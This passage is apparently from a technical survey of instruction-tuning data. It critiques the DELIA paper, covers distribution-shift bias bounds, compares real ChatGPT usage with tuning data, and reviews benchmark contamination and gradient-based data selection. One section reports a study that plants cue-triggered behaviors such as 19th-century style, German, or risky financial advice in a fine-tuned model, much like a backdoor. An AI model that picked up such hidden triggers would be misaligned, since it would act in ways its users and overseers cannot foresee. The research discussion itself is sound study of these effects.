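Averaging over the general data and taking the gradient gives

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta,p_g)\approx\nabla_\theta\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_d')+H(p_g)\big]-\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\Big[\frac{\epsilon(x)}{p_d'(x)}\Big],$$

where $H(p_g)$ is the entropy of the general data. Zeng and colleagues discard the last term because $\epsilon$ is small, and conclude that the gradient is large when the KL divergence is large.

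This is a mistake that a better approximation can't fix. The first bracket compares two fixed datasets that don't depend on the model's weights, so its gradient is exactly zero however far apart the datasets are. Only the discarded term could have a nonzero gradient. Without it, the derivation implies that training on general data never changes the model.

Its small size doesn't justify discarding it either, because a small quantity can still change quickly. The function $\sin(1000\theta)/1000$ never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 1.

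The ratio $\epsilon/p_d'$ is also not necessarily small, because the average is over general data and most general requests are very rare in the tuning set. If the tuning distribution gives a text a probability of 0.0001 and the model gives it 0.01, then $\epsilon/p_d'$ is 99. The true log-loss is 4.6, but the approximation gives −89.8, and the log-loss of a text can't be negative.

Measuring the divergence from the general data to the model, $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,q_\theta)$, doesn't rescue the argument. Its gradient is the gradient of the loss, but the size of a divergence doesn't determine the size of its gradient. Suppose half of the correct answers are "yes" and half are "no". A model that gives "yes" a probability of 1% has a divergence of 1.61 nats, and one that gives it a probability of one in a million has a divergence of 6.21. Yet their gradients with respect to the log-odds of "yes"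 are almost the same size, 0.49 and 0.50. A large divergence can even have a gradient of zero. Suppose a model has a single weight that sets its probability of "yes" for every prompt, and the correct answer is "yes" for half the prompts and "no" for the other half. Its loss is lowest when that probability is 0.5. The divergence is then 0.69 nats on each prompt, but the gradients from the two halves cancel.

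The remaining steps have problems of their own:

- The conclusion about large and small gradients is supposed to hold for a single general example, but a KL divergence between datasets is one number for the whole dataset and can't differ between examples.
- The gradient in question changes from that of the general data to that of the ideal task, without an argument connecting them.
- The assumption about distance uses $\mathrm{KL}(p_d'\,\|\,p_g)$, whereas the derivation uses $\mathrm{KL}(p_g\,\|\,p_d')$. Confirming the assumption would therefore not supply what the derivation needs.

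Finally, Zeng and colleagues assume that the gradients of the general data and the ideal task are approximately equal in length and direction, because the two losses follow similar curves during training. This assumption is the result they set out to prove. Similar curves are also weak evidence for it, since models learning French and chess notation could have identical loss curves. If the directions did match, general data alone would teach the task.

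### What could make buffering work

The effect could still be real even though the proof is flawed. The claim that diverse data produce cancelling gradients is right in one case, when the responses come from the model itself. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time, training on its sampled answers pushes the log-odds of "yes" up by 0.3 for 70% of them and down by 0.7 for the other 30%, which averages to zero. The diverse data in *DELIA* probably don't meet this condition. They contain 52,000 examples, the same number as Alpaca, a public collection that the paper cites as an example of diverse data when discussing its limitations. Alpaca's answers came from an OpenAI model, whereas *DELIA* tuned Llama 2 and Gemma.

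For a better account of how one example affects another, one can turn to Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives their decomposition for the first token of a response. If a model takes one small training step on prompt $x$ with response $y$, its log-probabilities on another prompt $x'$ change by about

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,A(x')\,K(x',x)\,G(x,y).$$

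Here $\eta$ is the step size and $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's output scores. $G$ is large when the model gave the supplied token a low probability. $K$ measures how strongly the two prompts depend on the same weights, and $A$ converts changes in scores into changes in log-probability. The formula has no term for divergence between datasets. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds, in an example with handwritten digits, that $K$ stays fairly stable during training, while $G$ sets the strength and direction of the change.

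The formula allows some buffering, in which other training examples partly offset a bias. Suppose the JSON examples have made a model answer everything in JSON. Recipe requests with plain answers would then have a large $G$ and push the model back towards prose, but mainly on prompts that share weights with recipe requests. They contain no evidence about how to respond when someone asks for an error check in different words, so the training data would also need examples of such rewordings.

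### The experiments in *DELIA*

The first practical test used Llama-2-7B-Chat and a dataset in which the model reads a question and an answer, then states in JSON whether the answer contains made-up content. The table gives the share of outputs that were valid JSON, by number of task examples.

| Method | 30 | 65 | 85 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tuning | 38.8% | 48.8% | 53.2% | 59.9% |
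| DELIA | 38.6% | 84.6% | 86.9% | 96.0% |

The untuned model scored 34.8%. With 100 task examples and 52,000 diverse ones, DELIA scored 36.1 points higher than ordinary tuning, but with 30 task examples it had no advantage.

Part of DELIA's lead may come from longer training. Every run made one pass through its data, with batches of 16 examples for small datasets and 64 for larger ones. Ordinary tuning on 100 examples therefore made about 7 weight updates, while DELIA made about 814. A comparison with the same number of updates would show how much the diverse data contributed.

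Producing JSON is also a format task, so it is an odd way to show that a model has learned more than format. The scoring program took the first part of the output enclosed in curly braces, repaired its quotation marks, and checked whether it could be parsed, but not whether the verdict inside was correct. In one of the paper's examples, the tuned model is given the answer "apple is purple" and reports in well-formed JSON that there is no hallucination. When told not to use the format, it gives the same wrong verdict in prose.

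Translation between English and Icelandic is a better test of capability. Zeng and colleagues trained Gemma-7B-it on news text and scored its translations with BLEURT, a trained model that compares them with human references.

| Method | English to Icelandic | Icelandic to English |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 0.3556 | 0.3650 |
| Ordinary tuning | 0.3628 | 0.3898 |
| Dictionary hints in the prompt | 0.4233 | 0.3420 |
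| DELIA | 0.4744 | 0.4273 |

DELIA's translation gains over ordinary tuning are about 31% into Icelandic and 10% into English. The abstract presents gains of 17.07% to 33.41% as improvements over ordinary tuning, but those are gains over the untuned model. The 31% and 10% figures are uncertain because the paper's ablation table, which lists results with parts of the method removed, swaps DELIA's two translation scores. If that table is correct, the gains are 18% and 22% respectively. The improvement is substantial either way, though the difference in the number of updates may affect this comparison too. The model could also have improved its scores without gaining new knowledge of Icelandic, for instance by learning to give the translation without adding a comment.

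The ablation was meant to show that reworded instructions and diverse data work only when combined. Removing the diverse data gave 59.9% on JSON, exactly the score of ordinary tuning. The corresponding translation scores exactly match those of the untuned model. One type of run seems unlikely to produce both matches, so these figures probably don't isolate the effect of rewording.

The run "without diversified downstream data" scored 7.4% on JSON, far below the untuned model's 34.8%. The label is ambiguous. If the run combined diverse data with task examples in their original fixed wording, then the diverse data did harm in the situation that buffering is supposed to improve. If the run had no task examples, it mostly trained the model to answer in prose, which would explain the low score, but then the ablation never tested diverse data with fixed wording.

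### Evidence for a different explanation

*DELIA*'s first author had already tested that combination in *Token-Efficient Leverage Learning in Large Language Models* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which mixed the same JSON dataset with Alpaca. The researchers added a fixed phrase, an "anchor prompt", to the task examples so that the model could distinguish them from general data. With 115 task examples, ordinary tuning reached 42% adherence to the JSON format and the mixture reached 99%, about the same as ordinary tuning on 883 examples. The anchor prompt also improved translation scores, so fixed wording was a useful cue in this study, although *DELIA* treats it as a source of bias.

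This suggests a simpler explanation for the JSON result in *DELIA*. The model sees 100 requests with a new token, answered in JSON, and 52,000 requests without it, answered in prose. It can learn to answer in JSON when the token appears. This rule is useful, but it depends on the token and does not require ideal features that work under any wording.

An experiment could test the buffering account by planting a known biased feature in the task data and then adding increasing amounts of diverse data. The account would be refuted if the model did not come to rely less on the feature. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) ran a related test in *Homeopathic Learning*. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 examples in which a user called Michael asked for the name of a bird and received one that had fallen out of use since the 1830s. When they then asked general questions as Michael, the model answered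 in a 19th-century manner 8.1% of the time. When they added 20,000 examples in which other users asked for the name of a bird and received one still in use, the rate for Michael rose to 71.9%, while it stayed low for other users.

Clean data therefore strengthened the link between an irrelevant cue and a behavior. Clarke and colleagues explain this with a regression model. When every old-fashioned answer follows both a bird question and the name Michael, either one can predict the style. Adding bird questions that don't mention Michael, with answers that aren't old-fashioned, leaves only the name as a reliable predictor. More training steps probably don't explain the effect. In a related experiment, where the planted behavior was answering Michael in German, repeating the original examples for as many steps as were used for the largest mixture produced no German.

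This result doesn't settle the case of *DELIA*, because the kind of added data matters. When Clarke and colleagues replaced the modern bird names with general instructions, the old-fashioned manner almost never appeared. But in another experiment, they used risky financial advice, which by itself made a model misbehave on every prompt. When they added a cue and general instruction data, the model misbehaved only on prompts with the cue. General data can apparently tie an existing behavior to a cue even when they can't create the behavior. Buffering would instead have to stop the model from relying on the cue.

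*DELIA* also predicts that the diverse data should include the great majority of potential features. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, found that variety in itself predicts little about accuracy. They fine-tuned models 751 times on mixtures of question types, with most questions generated from one set of neuroscience papers. On questions that combine several facts, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 20% to 22% after training on all seven other types, and to 34% when three of those types, including critiques of research methods, were left out. Which types a mixture contained explained 77% of the variation in accuracy on unseen mixtures, and the number of types explained 11%. Each run used 6,000 examples, so adding a type left fewer examples of the others. *DELIA* adds diverse data to the task data without replacing any of it, so any harm might be smaller.

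Zeng and colleagues expect the benefit of diverse data to have a limit. They reason that a model trained without diverse data learns only biased features, while with infinitely many diverse examples its features drift towards general ones, so some amount in between must be best. In their experiments, the task loss was still falling at 520 diverse examples per task example. The prediction as stated is hard to refute, because the best amount could always be higher than any tested. A sharper test would match the number of updates, keep the wording of the task fixed, and measure success on rewordings that appear nowhere in training. If diverse data did not improve performance on those rewordings, the buffering account would be wrong about the feature it was designed to explain.

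### Omitted-variable bias

Lin and colleagues start with a developer who has texts with correct answers from a source distribution $P$, such as the tuning distribution, and texts without answers from the target $Q$, and who wants to know the model's loss on the target. The standard method is to reweight the source examples so that they resemble the target.

For the online shop, delivery questions fall from 80% of the archived emails to 20% of the live chats, so each archived one gets a weight of $0.2/0.8=0.25$, while each refund question gets a weight of 4. With the model's error rates of 5% and 40% on the two types, the reweighted error is

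$$0.8\times0.25\times0.05+0.2\times4\times0.40=0.33,$$

the actual error in the chat as long as the type of question is all that has changed. A refinement called a doubly robust estimate adds a second model that predicts the loss on each text. It remains correct if either the weights or the predicted losses are right.

Both methods can use only what the text's numerical representation records. Lin and colleagues call that part of the shift observable and the rest unobservable. A variable can be unobservable because it is absent from the text, like the writer's age or intention, or because a human reader could see it in the text but the representation has lost it.

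If the representation records only whether a review contains "not", reweighting gives "did not work" and "could not be better" the same weight. The predicted error of the rule "not means negative" is therefore 10% on the other site, the same as in the tuning data. The true error there is 50%, so omitted-variable bias makes the estimate 40 percentage points too low.

The bound on this bias comes from Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues (2021), in *Long Story Short*, who derived it for estimates of causal effects. Let $L_s$ be the reweighted estimate and $L$ the true loss on the target. Then

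$$|L-L_s|\le|\rho|\,C_Y\,C_D\,\sigma\,\nu.$$

The developer can estimate $\sigma$ and $\nu$ from the data. In the review example, the loss is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value for reviews with "not" |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma$ | Typical error in predicting the loss from the representation | 0.3 |
| $\nu$ | Root mean square of the weights | 1 |
| $C_Y$ | How much the omitted variable improves the prediction of the loss | 1 |
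| $C_D$ | How much it adds to the variation in the weights | 1.33 |
| $\rho$ | Correlation between the resulting errors in loss and in weights | 1 |

Their product is 0.40, which equals the missing error. The correlation matters because an omitted variable causes bias only if the texts that become more common on the target are also systematically easier or harder for the model. Chernozhukov and colleagues give an example in which the omitted variable accounts for all the remaining variation in both treatment and outcome, yet causes no bias because the two errors are uncorrelated.

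Nobody can compute $\rho$, $C_Y$ or $C_D$ without the omitted variable, so the developer must assume a value for their product. Adding the bound to the reweighted estimate gives the worst case for that assumption. An assumed product of 0.5 would give $0.10+0.5\times0.3=25\%$ for the reviews, which is still far too optimistic. Lin and colleagues suggest calibrating the guess by hiding known features, or by comparing a simple representation with a richer one, and seeing how much the missing features matter. (Their formula for the worst case adds the margin to the loss that already takes account of the omitted variables. It has to be the reweighted estimate, since the other is the unknown quantity. They also define $\rho$ as a squared correlation, whereas Chernozhukov and colleagues use the correlation itself.)

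Lin and colleagues tried the method on GPT-4.1 with MATH, a set of competition problems, as the source. The targets were two altered versions of MATH, a simple one with surface changes such as new numbers and a hard one that changes the logic of the solution. The doubly robust estimate was too optimistic for both, and further off for the hard version. They then raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the worst-case estimate reached the true score. The required strength was much greater for the hard version under every representation they tried. For several older representations, $\nu^2$ was close to 1, which means they captured almost no difference between MATH and the hard version.

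The bound can also serve as a training objective, so that a model minimises its worst-case loss. In a partly artificial test on Amazon reviews, where the researchers knew which features they had hidden, the advantage over doubly robust training grew with the strength of the hidden features. On two real datasets, the advantage rose and then fell as the assumed strength increased, peaking at a strength of about 0.8 for judgements of emotion in sentences and about 0.06 for hate speech on social media. Finding those peaks required labels from the target, which a developer in this situation wouldn't have. The trained models were linear and used scores from word-category dictionaries, so the training results may not carry over to instruction tuning.

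The bound also depends on overlap, meaning that anything that can occur in the target must have some chance of occurring in the source. The shop's new returns policy breaks this condition because the archive has no emails from after the change. Even if the date is treated as the omitted variable, no finite weights on the existing emails can correct for the missing ones.

If the strength of the omitted variables is chosen after the true loss is known, it can be set to explain almost any gap between the estimated and true loss, so a good fit is weak evidence. If a developer sets the strength in advance, a true loss above the bound shows that the chosen strength was too low or that an assumption was false. The claim that a particular variable causes a gap is easier to refute, because adding that variable to the representation should close the gap. For the reviews, recording the phrase around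 "not" would move the estimate from 10% to the correct 50%. For GPT-4.1, one could label each problem with the method its solution requires and estimate the score again. If the estimate were still too optimistic, the gap would have another cause, perhaps that the model had memorised answers from MATH.

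## How tuning data differ from real use and from tests

In the early 2020s, nearly half of the requests that OpenAI's customers typed into its test page were for a new piece of writing, whereas the academic collections then available for instruction tuning focused on tasks that a program could score, such as classification. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, measured the distribution of customer requests and compared models tuned on each kind of data.

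### Customers' requests and academic collections

Ouyang and colleagues made InstructGPT from GPT-3. They first used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on responses written by contractors, then reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce responses that people are predicted to prefer. Their contractors also sorted customers' requests by type.

| Type of request | Share |
|---|---|
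| Generating new text | 45.6% |
| Open question answering | 12.4% |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% |
| Chat | 8.4% |
| Rewriting | 6.6% |
| Summarising | 4.2% |
| Classification | 3.5% |
| Answering questions about a supplied text | 2.6% |
| Extracting information | 1.9% |
| Other | 3.5% |

The requests came from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, mainly from people using an early InstructGPT model there. The researchers removed near-duplicates, kept at most 200 prompts per user, and left out requests sent through customers' own products. Over 96% of the data was in English.

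For the first InstructGPT models, contractors had to write the training requests themselves, because users of the original GPT-3 seldom phrased their prompts as instructions. The target distribution therefore depends partly on the model, since people send more instructions to a model that can follow them.

The researchers then tuned one copy of the largest GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Both collections consist of academic datasets rewritten as instructions. On requests from customers who did not appear in the training data, contractors preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

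InstructGPT had the advantage of reinforcement learning, so the version trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone is a fairer comparison for the FLAN and T0 models. The SFT version was trained on only about 13,000 prompts, yet the FLAN model beat it in just 29.8% of comparisons and the T0 model in 26.8%. Ouyang and colleagues say this is because classification and question answering make up only about 18% of customers' requests and because academic datasets lack variety.

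Both reasons are plausible, but the datasets also differed in their responses. OpenAI's contractors wrote the SFT model's training responses and also judged the outputs. A model that had learned to give one-line answers could lose on a request for a story even if it could write a story.

After reinforcement learning on customers' requests, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several academic tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in training updates on pretraining text greatly reduced these declines.

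### What people ask chatbots

The largest study of more recent use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which classified a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer product. The sample contained 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*. A language model assigned each message to a topic, with up to ten earlier messages as context.

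Practical guidance, such as tutoring or a workout plan, made up 28.3% of messages, writing 28.1%, seeking information 21.3%, and computer programming only 4.2%. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of the total.

The sample leaves out business and education accounts, users under 18, and logged-out users, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. It also leaves out programmers who use models through coding tools, so 4.2% probably understates the demand for programming across all uses of language models.

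The mix also changed quickly. UNU reports that from mid-2024 to mid-2025, information seeking rose from 14% to 24% of messages while writing fell from 36% to 24%. Technical help fell from about 12% to 5% over roughly the same period. The two declines alone imply a total variation distance of at least about 0.19 between the start and end of the year. A tuning set that matched users' requests in mid-2024 would have been at least that far off a year later.

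The share of work-related messages continues to fall in newer data releases. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes data from 100,000 conversations in which it declined steadily through December 2025. OpenAI now publishes regular updates from a sample that runs to September 2026, but the sample covers only Free, Go, Plus and Pro accounts, which individuals usually manage themselves.

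*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its title with the larger study, found a similar shift in topics in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Writing and technical help dominated the early non-work conversations, and practical guidance and information seeking rose later.

Public chat collections differ in how they select users. WildChat offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to collect the conversations, which probably discouraged people with private matters to discuss. *ShareChat* (2025) covers five chatbots very unevenly, with 101,989 conversations from ChatGPT and 946 from Claude in one of its analyses.

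Estimates of how often people discuss a topic can vary considerably with the sample. In *ThoughtTrace* (2026), 6.2% of conversations are about relationships, whereas relationships and personal reflection together make up 1.9% of messages in the large ChatGPT study. Some of the difference may arise because the two define topics differently and because one counts conversations while the other counts messages.

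Real requests are also short. The median user message in *ThoughtTrace* has 13 tokens. In the collection by Wang and colleagues described earlier, the task definition averages 56.6 words, not counting the input the model has to work on.

### How developers choose the mixture

Developers rarely use figures like these to decide how much of each task to include. Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* that developers commonly sample all tasks equally, sample them in proportion to dataset size, or use hand-made rules. Suppose a pool has 90,000 classification examples and 10,000 letters. Letters make up 10% of the training data if the developer samples by size and 50% if each task gets an equal share, regardless of how many users want letters.

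Chanda and colleagues propose calculating the mixture instead. They tune a separate model on each of 309 tasks and measure how well each model predicts the responses of the other tasks. Tasks that resemble many others get more weight, but similar tasks reduce each other's weight. This keeps near-copies from taking up most of the mixture, such as the several well-known datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another. However, the method judges how representative a task is by comparing it with the rest of the pool. If the pool contains no personal advice, the mixture won't either.

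Tuning data can resemble the tests even when the data differ greatly from users' requests. Chanda and colleagues note that FLAN shares datasets with SuperGLUE, a suite of language-understanding tests. Two of the shared datasets are RTE, on whether one text implies another, and COPA, on causes and effects.

### Leaked questions and practice on the same task

Training on the test questions, known as leakage, lets a model memorise the answers, and researchers agree that this invalidates the score. Training on other questions of the same kind gives the model practice at the task, as past exam papers do for a student.

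Developers can search training data for leaked test questions. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, using exact matches, near-duplicate searches and comparisons of meaning. Such a check can catch copies and paraphrases, but it isn't designed to flag a new arithmetic problem just because the test also contains arithmetic.

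Researchers disagree about which kinds of training for a benchmark are legitimate. *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater* (2023) counts training on a benchmark's official training set as leakage, along with training on its test questions and prompts. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) distinguishes contamination by individual test items from "biased overtraining" on a task, but treats both as cheating. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) treats training on the task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable.

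Whether tuning a model on tasks like those in a test makes its score misleading seems to depend on the claim the score is meant to support. Such tuning is harmless if the claim is that the model can do school arithmetic. It is misleading if the claim is that one developer's pretraining method produces better reasoning than another's, and only one of the two models was tuned this way. It also undermines any claim that a model can do a task "zero-shot", meaning without having seen examples of it.

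In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2023) tested the zero-shot claim by searching the tuning data of two early chat models, Alpaca and Vicuna, for examples of 16 classification tasks. Both models were tuned from LLaMA, so their scores could be compared with LLaMA's. Alpaca's data contained 8 examples of a movie-review sentiment task, and Alpaca scored 14.6% higher than LLaMA on that task. Vicuna's data contained 33 examples of judging whether one text implies another, and Vicuna scored 10.6% higher than LLaMA on RTE, which tests this.

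Their results average a gain of 10.0% in the five cases where they found more than one example and a loss of 2.3% in the 18 cases where they found none. But those 18 cases ranged from a loss of 23.2% to a gain of 24.2%, so the other five are weak evidence that the examples caused the gains.

The search could also miss examples, because four of the tasks had no typical wording to search for. Vicuna could produce training examples for two of those four when asked, which suggests it had been trained on some. Li and Flanigan therefore warn that finding no examples does not prove there were none.

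### Older and newer models after the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues avoided the search by training every model on the same practice data and checking whether the differences between models remained. They used 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion weights. They divided the models at November 2023 because developers' reports began around then to mention instruction data in pretraining, or pretraining data chosen for its effect on benchmark scores.

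The main benchmarks were GSM8K and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. To compare models of different sizes, the researchers fitted the equation

$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r.$$

$A$ is a model's accuracy and $C$ is the amount of pretraining computation. Accuracy stays at $r$, the level of random guessing, until $\log C$ reaches $c_e$, and then rises at a rate of $\alpha$. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same pretraining computation. $\theta$ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

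The researchers then fine-tuned every model on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks and tested it on MMLU. For the GSM8K test, they fine-tuned the models on about 600,000 math problems. Older models improved far more than newer ones, and newer models lost almost all of their advantage on both tests. The same fine-tuned models had less uniform results on five harder benchmarks.

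| Benchmark | Share of the gap that disappeared | Is the remaining gap significant? |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Nearly all | No |
| GSM8K | Nearly all | No |
| GPQA (science questions) | Nearly all | No |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | Nearly all | No |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 40% | No |
| MATH, hardest level | 33% | Yes |
| MMLU Pro | 19% | Yes |

Some of the remaining gap may arise because MMLU Pro questions have ten options, while most of the practice questions had four. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options, the gap fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer statistically significant, though this doesn't show that it was zero.

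Models with more pretraining computation still scored higher after the fine-tuning, so it did not make all models alike. The researchers also recreated the gap between newer and older models by fine-tuning copies of the older ones. The difference between the copies and the originals was similar to the original gap, and further training of both removed it.

Changing the format of the questions gives the clearest evidence of what the newer models had learned. Tests commonly score a model on a question such as "Which gas do plants take in?" in one of two ways. Some present only the question and check which full answer, "carbon dioxide" or "helium", the model gives the highest probability. Others list the answers as A to D and have the model choose a letter.

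On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage when the researchers scored full answers, the usual method for those tests. A large gap appeared when they used lettered options. On MMLU, which normally uses letters, the gap disappeared when they scored full answers. Leaked MMLU questions could not explain a gap on ARC and HellaSwag that appeared only with lettered options. The newer models' advantage seems to have come almost entirely from being better at answering multiple-choice questions, not from knowing more.

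The GSM8K result can be interpreted differently, because training on 600,000 mathematics problems may well have taught the older models to solve new ones, which would be a gain in capability. The equal scores suggest that the newer models' lead came from relevant training, but not that it was only a matter of format.

The estimate for GSM8K is also imprecise. In a causal analysis, the newer models' estimated advantage after accounting for practice was 0.0 points, with a standard error of 3.2. The data are therefore compatible with the newer models being up to about 6 points better or worse after that adjustment.

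Giving models equal practice also changed their individual rankings. On GSM8K, models moved by an average of 7.7 places, and one moved by 21. Some models that had seemed unable to do a task lacked only practice. Before fine-tuning, older models beat guessing on MMLU only if their pretraining used at least about $10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. After 64,000 practice questions, they needed about $6\times10^{20}$.

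The pattern was similar in 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, although the original gap between older and newer ones was smaller. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the gaps may differ today. A developer who wants to treat a benchmark gain as a gain in capability would still need to give both models the same task-specific training first, or test them in a format that neither has been trained on.

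Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, try to separate these influences for each test question. They rate questions on 18 scales, including the knowledge and reasoning required. One scale measures how unusual the question is, since a model may answer a common type of question correctly because it saw similar data in training. They also rate how easily the answer can be guessed, which matters most for multiple choice.

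### Why a gap does not establish a cause

The online shop's model did worse on refund questions, which made up only 20% of its tuning data. The shortage of refund examples might be the cause, or refund questions might be harder for any model because the answer depends on dates and exceptions. To find out, the shop would have to tune a second model on more refund examples and keep everything else the same.

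A gap between tuning data and later tasks does not always cause failure. InstructGPT could summarise code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English, even though its tuning data contained very few examples of either. It had probably learned much of what these tasks require during pretraining.

Records of real requests may also omit some of what users need, because users may stop asking for things that a model does badly, just as users of the original GPT-3 seldom gave it instructions. Comparing the tuning data with these records would then make the data look closer to users' needs than they are.

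Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues intervened by fine-tuning the models, but they could not observe how much task-relevant data the newer models had been trained on in pretraining, because most developers do not publish their pretraining data. Their causal conclusion therefore assumes that training on task-relevant data has much the same effect after pretraining as during it.

They checked this assumption by training a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their pretraining computation and GSM8K score. It was right 73.9% of the time, but only 52.5% after the older models were trained on 64,000 problems, which is barely better than guessing. This supports the assumption as far as scores are concerned, but two models can reach the same score by relying on different features.

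## Whether closer data produce better models

Data-selection experiments can test whether a gap between tuning data and a target task harms a model, because researchers can vary how close the training examples are to the target while keeping the model, the number of examples and the training procedure the same.

Most of these experiments study targeted instruction selection. The online shop, for example, might have 20 live chats with good answers, a public pool of 200,000 instruction examples on many subjects, and the budget to train on 1,000 of them. It wants to pick the 1,000 that will most improve the model's answers in live chat.

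Let $Q$ be the set of target examples and $\theta_S$ the model's weights after training on a subset $S$ of the pool. The shop would like the subset that minimises

$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\ell(\theta_S;q),$$

the average loss on its 20 chats, which stand in for all future ones. Nobody can search for this subset directly. There are more than $10^{1500}$ ways to choose 500 examples from a pool of 198,000, and checking each would require a training run. Selection methods therefore score the candidates by their similarity to the target examples and train on those that score well.

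### Embeddings, hidden states and gradients

The score depends on how the method represents an example. The option that takes the least compute is a text embedding from a small network trained to compare sentences. This embedding is the same whichever model the developer intends to tune.

Hidden states are the numbers that the model itself computes for each token while making a prediction. Nayak and colleagues average them across the tokens in each example, giving later tokens more weight, to get one list of numbers per example. In a three-token text, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. The method then compares candidates with target examples by cosine similarity, as it does with embeddings.

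Gradients compare the effects of training. If the model takes a small step of size $\eta$ on a candidate $z$, its loss on a target example $q$ changes by about

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(q)\cdot\nabla\ell(z).$$

Suppose a model has only two weights and the target example's gradient is (2, 1). A candidate with gradient (1, 1) has a dot product of 3 with the target's gradient, so one training step on it at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers the target loss by about 0.03. If the candidate's gradient is (−1, 1) instead, the dot product is −1 and the same step raises the target loss by about 0.01.

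Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, turned this formula into a practical method with four steps:

1. Train the model with LoRA on a random 5% of the pool for four passes, and save a copy after each pass.
2. For each copy, compute the gradient of every target example and the weight update that every candidate would cause. The update follows Adam, a common training algorithm that rescales gradients using a record of earlier ones.
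3. Compress each gradient and update to 8,192 numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the angles between them.
4. Take the cosine similarity between each candidate's update and the target gradient, weight it by the learning rate, and add up the results for the four copies.

Using the cosine removes the effect of a gradient's size, which tends to be smaller for long responses because the loss is an average over tokens. With the plain dot product, the method strongly favoured short responses and produced worse models.

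Which training example counts as closest can depend on the representation used to compare them. For one Bengali question with a passage to answer it from, the closest example by hidden states was also in Bengali but was about detecting hate speech. Using LESS, which compares gradients, the closest was in English but had the same task, question answering.

Xia and colleagues selected 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples and trained Llama 2 7B on them. They tested the model on MMLU, BBH and TyDiQA (questions about passages in nine languages).

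| Training data | MMLU | TyDiQA | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5% | 46.5 | 52.7 | 38.9 |
| 5% by word statistics | 47.6 | 52.7 | 39.8 |
| 5% by hidden states | 45.0 | 46.8 | 36.7 |
| 5% by LESS | 50.2 | 56.2 | 41.5 |
| Whole pool | 51.6 | 54.0 | 43.2 |

With one model, LESS beat the other selection methods on all three tests, but it beat training on the whole pool only on TyDiQA. Across three models, it beat training on the whole pool in five of nine cases. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, though developers could reuse them for another target task.

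The training in the first step turned out to be essential. With gradients from the untuned base model, the average score was 46.2, barely above the 46.0 of random selection, compared with 49.3 for the full method. (The untuned model has no Adam record, so this version also had to use plain gradients.)

### Ten distance bands

A selection method combines a representation with a rule for choosing examples, so the success of LESS doesn't show that closeness in general improves a model. Earlier studies changed both at once, often along with the pool and the budget, but Nayak and colleagues varied the representation and the rule separately.

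Their pool was a sample of Tülu V2 with about 198,000 usable examples, and the model was again Llama 2 7B. The five target tasks were BBH, GSM8K, TyDiQA, Codex (programming problems) and MMLU-Pro. The number of target examples ranged from 8 for GSM8K to 81 for BBH.

For each representation, they ordered the pool round-robin, repeatedly going through the target examples and picking the closest remaining candidate for each. They split this ordering into ten bands, from closest to farthest, and trained a separate model on 500 examples from each. If distance matters, the loss on the target examples should rise and the test score should fall with each farther band.

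When distance was measured with gradients, loss rose steadily with distance on all five tasks, and the closest band always had the lowest loss. With embeddings and hidden states, loss correlated weakly or inconsistently with distance. The farthest band sometimes had the lowest loss, as on BBH with hidden states and on MMLU-Pro with embeddings.

Gradients succeeded partly because LESS looks for data that should lower the loss on the target examples, and the researchers measured the loss on those same examples. Test scores are a more independent check. Gradient distance correlated strongly with them in the expected direction on four of the five tasks, though each correlation is based on only ten bands.

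A lower loss also did not guarantee a higher score. In the closest band, models trained on data chosen by embeddings had a much higher loss than models trained on data chosen by gradients, but scored better on four of the five tasks. A model can get better at predicting the wording of target responses without solving more problems, and an arithmetic test usually checks only the final number.

The researchers then divided the closest band into ten narrower ones. Gradient distance still ranked these correctly by loss, but the models trained on them had similar test scores. Finding the very closest examples seems to matter much less than avoiding the distant ones.

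### Larger budgets, other pools and newer models

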